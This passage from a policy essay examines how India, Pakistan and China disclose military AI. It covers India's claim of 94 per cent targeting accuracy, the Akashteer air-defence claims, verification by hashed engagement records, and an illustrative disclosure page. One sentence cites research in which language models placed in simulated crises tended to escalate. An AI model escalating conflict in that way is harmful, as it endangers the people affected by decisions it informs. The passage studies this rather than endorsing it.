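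The framework did not reassure Pakistani analysts. The commentary in The News, by a researcher at an Islamabad think tank and a university lecturer, lists its launch among India's efforts to expand its military AI. That reading was easy to reach because, according to the government portal IndiaAI, the Chief of Defence Staff used the launch to stress how AI was revolutionising warfare. The framework might have made a different impression if India had published it with an example of a system that failed its tests.

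### What India claimed about May 2025

India has said more about its use of AI in the four-day conflict than about any other military use. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters that the army had combined live data with 26 years of records on Pakistani movements. He said this let it predict with 94 per cent accuracy where a gun or missile unit would be, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. The army used 23 applications in all, including a weather forecast for long-range artillery.

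Nobody outside the Indian forces has verified the 94 per cent figure, and reports differ on what it measures. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* gives it as the accuracy of "locating and enabling targeting". Another Tribune headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, makes it sound like a rate of successful strikes, but a strike can still miss a gun that has been located.

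The figure is ambiguous even as a claim about finding guns. Suppose Pakistan had 200 guns near the border. If the software named 50 positions and 47 of them held a gun, it was right 94 per cent of the time but left 153 guns hidden. If it named 400 positions and 188 of them held a gun, it found 94 per cent of the guns, though more than half its guesses were wrong. Sahni also did not say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

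Sahni also offered reassurances, saying that the strikes kept a "human in the loop". Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that he also said the army had not aimed the tools at any specific country and meant to deploy them along all of India's borders. Pakistan is unlikely to accept that the tools are not aimed at it, because the software was built on 26 years of its own army's movements. China may not welcome the plan to use them on every border. His mention of missile units is the most worrying part for Pakistan, which keeps short-range nuclear missiles on vehicles. If Pakistani officers believe the 94 per cent figure, they have a reason to disperse those missiles earlier in the next crisis.

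The claims about Akashteer are bolder. Akashteer is a set of vehicle-mounted control centres that combine data from army radars into one picture and share it with guns and missile units. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau says in *Akashteer* that the network "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. The release gives no count of projectiles or shots. India's own military briefing on 10 May had reported limited damage at four air force stations. Both statements can be true only if "every" covers just the targets that Akashteer handled. Another Press Information Bureau release credits a wider network, including a separate grid against drones. India displayed debris from the attacks, which shows that Pakistan fired but not how much got through. In 2026, Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi's *Battlefield of the future* repeated the unverified claim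 in a discussion of AI and warfare, although the original release never uses the term AI.

Indian sources also differ on how much of the firing was automated. The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025) quotes an officer who said that the system "automatically tasked" the nearest guns to fire at drones. The trade magazine DefStrat goes further, saying that the air force's linked network enabled "automated weapons release permissions", a claim no official account seems to confirm. A computer could choose the gun while a soldier still decided whether to fire. Soldiers probably had time to make that decision against drones, since India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them towards 36 places on the night of 8–9 May, or about ten per place. But India has not published who approved the shots.

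The army's position has not become clearer since. In January 2026 its director-general of information systems, Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, told Bhattacharjya both that command authority remained firmly with people and that work on "fully autonomous combat roles" was in progress.

### Pakistan's short record and China's scattered one

Pakistan has revealed little beyond the names of institutions. The News lists a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, which the air force set up by 2020 along with a course on cognitive electronic warfare. It also lists an army Centre of Emerging Technologies, opened in 2022 to study AI for cybersecurity. In 2018 the government gave a national robotics centre $1.67 million for three projects that sound largely civilian. The air force's Golden Eagle exercise of February 2026 was more of a display. Sahar Khan writes in a commentary for APLN that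 crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The air force described the conditions as "highly contested, congested and degraded", but Khan reports no results.

Pakistan has not published any known equivalent of India's testing framework, or explained how its own drones and air defences meet the standard of meaningful human control that it urges other states to adopt. An Indian analyst might learn more from the foreign manufacturers of Pakistan's drones, which include the Turkish TB2 and the Chinese CH-4. The News describes Pakistan's military use of AI as relatively limited. That may be accurate, but an Indian planner could also read it as an attempt to make India look like the only one rapidly pursuing military AI.

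China's official papers mostly set out principles, and the specific information is in publications that were not written to inform India. A 2018 Tsinghua University report cited by Saalman warns that AI reconnaissance could expose mobile missile launchers, and suggests that defenders attack the enemy's sensors or deceive them. It also says that better reconnaissance might give rivals who distrust each other more credible information. Indian readers can learn from such reports what Chinese experts fear, but university researchers do not speak for the Chinese armed forces.

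Procurement notices are more direct evidence of what armed forces want. In 2020 Chinese military units and state aerospace institutes ordered underwater vehicles, communications for drone swarms, software to simulate satellites and an AI platform for detecting cyberattacks. Such notices are meant to find suppliers, so they show what a unit wanted that year but not whether the product worked or reached soldiers. Reports on Chinese systems also contain impressive figures that no outsider has confirmed. According to an April 2022 report, the Jilin-1 satellite identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so the figure does not show how many objects the satellite missed. The September 2025 parade in Beijing, which included uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines, was plainly meant for show.

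| Disclosure | Seems meant to | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| India: 75 products, 2022 | impress | the products exist |
| India: trustworthy-AI framework, 2024 | reassure | the principles exist, but not which systems meet them |
| India: 94 per cent accuracy, 2025 | impress | nothing so far |
| India: Akashteer stopped every projectile, 2025 | impress | nothing so far, and India reported some damage |
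| Pakistan: AI centres | impress | the centres exist |
| Pakistan: Golden Eagle exercise, 2026 | impress | the exercise took place |
| China: papers on human control | reassure | the wording |
| China: journals and procurement notices | inform researchers and suppliers | what a unit wanted to buy |
| China: parade, 2025 | impress | the hardware exists |

### Why software is harder to vouch for than missiles

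If a government declares 100 missile silos, rivals can use satellites to check the number. A satellite photograph of an Akashteer vehicle shows a truck with antennas, but not what its software does. An inspector standing next to the truck would learn little more without access to the code, the settings and the crew's orders.

Software updates cause a second problem. A new missile takes years to develop, and other countries can watch its test flights over the sea. Engineers can change software overnight, sometimes just by changing a setting. Suppose an air defence system gives its operator ten seconds to approve each shot and holds its fire if the operator does nothing. After an update, it gives the operator ten seconds to object and fires if the operator does nothing. A person is involved both times, and the system looks the same from outside. If India had published an honest description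 in January and installed the update in March, the description would be wrong even though nobody had meant to lie.

Armed forces also use much of the same AI as civilian industry. Saalman cites reports that Chinese military researchers connected an experimental system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, and that the Chinese armed forces use the DeepSeek model for non-combat support work. A neighbouring state that learned the model's name would not know whether a unit used it for hospital records or intelligence reports. Suppliers may also limit what a government can reveal. India's Rafale fighters use an image-processing accelerator made by the French company Thales, which probably has views on what India may publish.

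There is no agreed wording for human control. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the American rules on autonomous weapons, objects to the phrase "in the loop" for conventional weapons because he thinks it wrongly implies that someone supervises a weapon from launch to impact. The American rules instead require "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a May 2025 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, India described full autonomy as a machine identifying, selecting and engaging a target with no human in the loop. It wanted the definition to exclude uncrewed vehicles and existing systems whose actions a person approves or only monitors. Under this definition, India could truthfully promise not to use fully autonomous weapons and still let a computer choose targets while an officer only monitored it.

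### Checking a claim of human control

Most recent research on verifying AI concerns much larger systems. In a 2025 RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check agreements on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. They caution that many of these technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing, and their study covers only AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips. These methods could eventually help with a large military language model, like the one the Indian army is developing. But software that classifies radar tracks may run on a single computer in a truck, so a neighbour would have no data centre to monitor.

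An older proposal fits air defence better. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep sealed records of each use of force. In outline, it could work like this between India and Pakistan:

1. When an Indian unit fires, its system saves what the operator saw, who the operator was and which button he pressed.
2. The system computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents.
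3. India sends the hash to Pakistan, or to a third party, on the same day.
4. If Pakistan later questions one shooting, India hands over that record only. Pakistan computes the hash again and compares the two.

If the hashes match, India has not altered the record since that day. Pakistan still could not tell whether the operator understood what he saw, or whether the software had faked the button press from the start. India could also leave out some shootings, but Pakistan knows how many drones it lost. If it lost 40 over Indian positions and India had sent only 25 hashes, Pakistan could ask about the other 15, although some might have crashed or lost their signal. India would have to accept that Pakistan could count Indian engagements, and that each record India handed over would show what Indian radars could see. This is a lot to ask of an army during a conflict, so the method would be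 easier to try first on peacetime incidents.

Testing gives a different kind of assurance. Suppose India wants to show that its software mistakes an airliner for a missile less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n tests without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 tests. India would therefore need about 3,000 realistic, error-free tests to be 95 per cent confident, and it might have to repeat them after a major update. These tests would provide little evidence of how the software behaves under jamming. Pakistan could not attend the tests, but it could see from the published standard whether India required 3,000 tests or 30.

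### What to publish first

The ranking below starts with the disclosures that would reassure a suspicious neighbour the most while helping an attacker the least. Nobody has measured either effect, so the order is based on argument.

| | What to publish | How much it reassures | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident reports | a lot, because they are embarrassing | small, once engineers have fixed the fault |
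| 2 | Deployment areas | a lot, where the neighbour can look | small for wide zones, great for exact positions |
| 3 | Review procedures | some | almost none |
| 4 | Categories of use | some | small |
| 5 | Test standards | a little | small |
| 6 | Principles | hardly at all | none |
| 7 | Performance data | hardly at all, and may alarm | great |
| 8 | Code | hardly at all | very great |

Accident reports come first because a state that only wanted to look responsible would prefer not to write them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of peaceful states and 20 per cent of hostile states would publish one. By the Bayes calculation used earlier, a neighbour that was 30 per cent confident of India's peaceful intentions would become 56 per cent confident after India published one. A full report on the stray BrahMos missile of 2022 would have been more convincing than India's two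 brief explanations, but it would have needed to leave out anything that showed how to cause the same failure on purpose.

Disclosing where a system is deployed is informative when soldiers across the border can see whether the claim is true. Bhattacharjya describes an Indian robot called the silent sentry, which slides along a rail on fences at the border with Pakistan and looks for people and faces. If the robot is unarmed, India could say so and add that it never leaves its rail. Pakistani soldiers could check with binoculars whether it stays on the rail, and perhaps whether it is unarmed. Disclosing the exact positions of air defence units would help an attacker, so India would have to name only the regions where they are deployed.

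Published review procedures show who must approve a weapon before soldiers use it. The American directive on autonomous weapons is public and requires senior officials to review some systems before development and again before deployment. A neighbour can learn from such a document which officials would be answerable if something went wrong, but not whether they do the job well.

Categories of use matter because the same kind of AI can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it does. The Indian army has a tool called Sama Drishti, which lets commanders ask questions about operations in ordinary language. Saalman cites research in which language models placed in simulated crises tended to escalate, partly because their training data contained more writing about how wars escalate than about how they end. Pakistan would therefore want to know whether Sama Drishti only summarises reports or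 also recommends strikes, which India could disclose in one sentence.

Principles are worth publishing because doing so carries no risk, but they reveal little because every government endorses much the same ones. Performance data are a poor choice because a high score would alarm a neighbour and a low one would expose weaknesses to exploit. If India disclosed that its radars often lost drones below 50 metres, Pakistan would fly its drones at 40. Code is worse, because an attacker could search it for ways to fool the system, and a neighbour could not tell whether the published version was the one in use.

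### One page about one air defence system

Suppose India published a single page on a system like Akashteer. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a neighbour learns | What a targeter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | tracks aircraft, drones and missiles, and suggests which unit should respond | the system does not select targets on the ground | nothing new |
| Nuclear link | sends no alert directly to nuclear command | a false track should reach people before it reaches nuclear forces | a hint about how India separates its networks |
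| Who approves a shot | an officer, for any slow aircraft that could be carrying people | a lost pilot is less likely to be shot down | a way to gain seconds by making a drone fly like a crewed aircraft |
| Loss of contact | no unit gains extra authority to fire automatically | jamming will not set off automatic fire | little, because the entry omits whether units keep firing |
| Area | India's western and northern regions | very little | very little |
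| Testing | a team independent of the developer tests every major update | someone checks the developer's work | little, if India withholds the dates |
| Accidents | two wrong identifications last year, neither followed by a shot | India admits errors, so a future one may also be an error | little, if India withholds the cause until it has a fix |
| Questions | a duty officer, reachable at any hour | whom to ask before retaliating | a channel for false or distracting queries |

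The entry on approval is the hardest to get right. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve a shot, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres in that time. A subsonic cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 kilometres, and a supersonic one like the BrahMos more than 9. India could promise human approval for slow aircraft without weakening its defences much, but the same promise for fast missiles might let some through. The page therefore covers only slow aircraft that could be carrying people. A careful Pakistani reader would notice the omission and assume, probably correctly, that faster targets get less human attention, but he would assume this without the page too.

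An honest ministry might also struggle with the nuclear entry. According to the press bureau's release, Akashteer connects to the air force's own control network, and some Indian air force jets can carry nuclear weapons. A claim of "no link to nuclear forces" might therefore be untrue, and a later leak would make readers doubt everything else on the page. The narrower wording, that the system sends no alert *directly* to nuclear command, is less reassuring but easier to defend.

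Most of the page would give an attacker less information than India has already published. In its 2025 release, India named four kinds of radar that feed Akashteer and said the whole system moves on vehicles. The page leaves out the radars, reaction times and number of units. The release did not cover who approves a shot or what happens when a link fails, which a Pakistani air commander would most want to know. India could have reassured Pakistan more and revealed less by writing for that commander instead of for an Indian audience.

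Updates would still make the page outdated. India could promise to reissue it within 30 days of any change to the entries on approval or loss of contact. Pakistan could not enforce this, but if a shooting contradicted the page and India had not revised it, Pakistan would have a specific complaint.

China would also read the page but would find little of use in it, because most of the entries concern rules for soldiers that apply whichever neighbour they face. A page on targeting software would be much harder to write, since Pakistan would most want to know which of its units the software searches for.

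### What would show that a neighbour had changed its mind

An Indian disclosure has worked only if Pakistani officers' expectations of India have changed. A friendly statement from Pakistan's Foreign Office would be little evidence of that. If it came during a thaw in relations, the thaw might explain both the disclosure and the welcome. The commentary in The News shows that a neighbour can also read a document meant to reassure as another sign of an arms race.

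Pakistani officials' behaviour would be better evidence. In a drone incident, they might call the duty officer named on India's page before asking for permission to retaliate. They might start quoting the page when they complained to India, which would at least show that they regarded it as a standard India could break. Pakistan might also publish its own page with the same fields, though that would be weaker evidence if India had demanded a reply.

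Comparing a subject that a state has disclosed with one it hasn't would help to separate the effect of disclosure from that of a general change in relations. Suppose India published a page about its air defences and nothing about its targeting software. If Pakistani analysts became less worried about both over the next year, relations had probably improved. If they became less worried only about air defence, the page had probably helped.

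Researchers could test this more quickly with retired officers and officials. They could give half of them the page and half the 2025 press release, then describe a case where an Indian unit has fired across the Line of Control and ask whether it was an attack or a mistake. If half of those who read the release said it was an attack, detecting a fall to 35 per cent among those who read the page would take about 170 people in each group, at conventional levels of significance and power. Few Pakistani think tanks could find 340 such people, and retired officers at a desk are under much less pressure than serving ones in a crisis. A smaller experiment could still detect a large effect, or show which entries readers found alarming.

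Either way, researchers would need a measurement from before the disclosure. The survey that Repussard and colleagues describe, conducted before the Istanbul dialogue, is already a rough baseline. If one of the governments published such a page, the same institute could ask its questions again and compare the answers.
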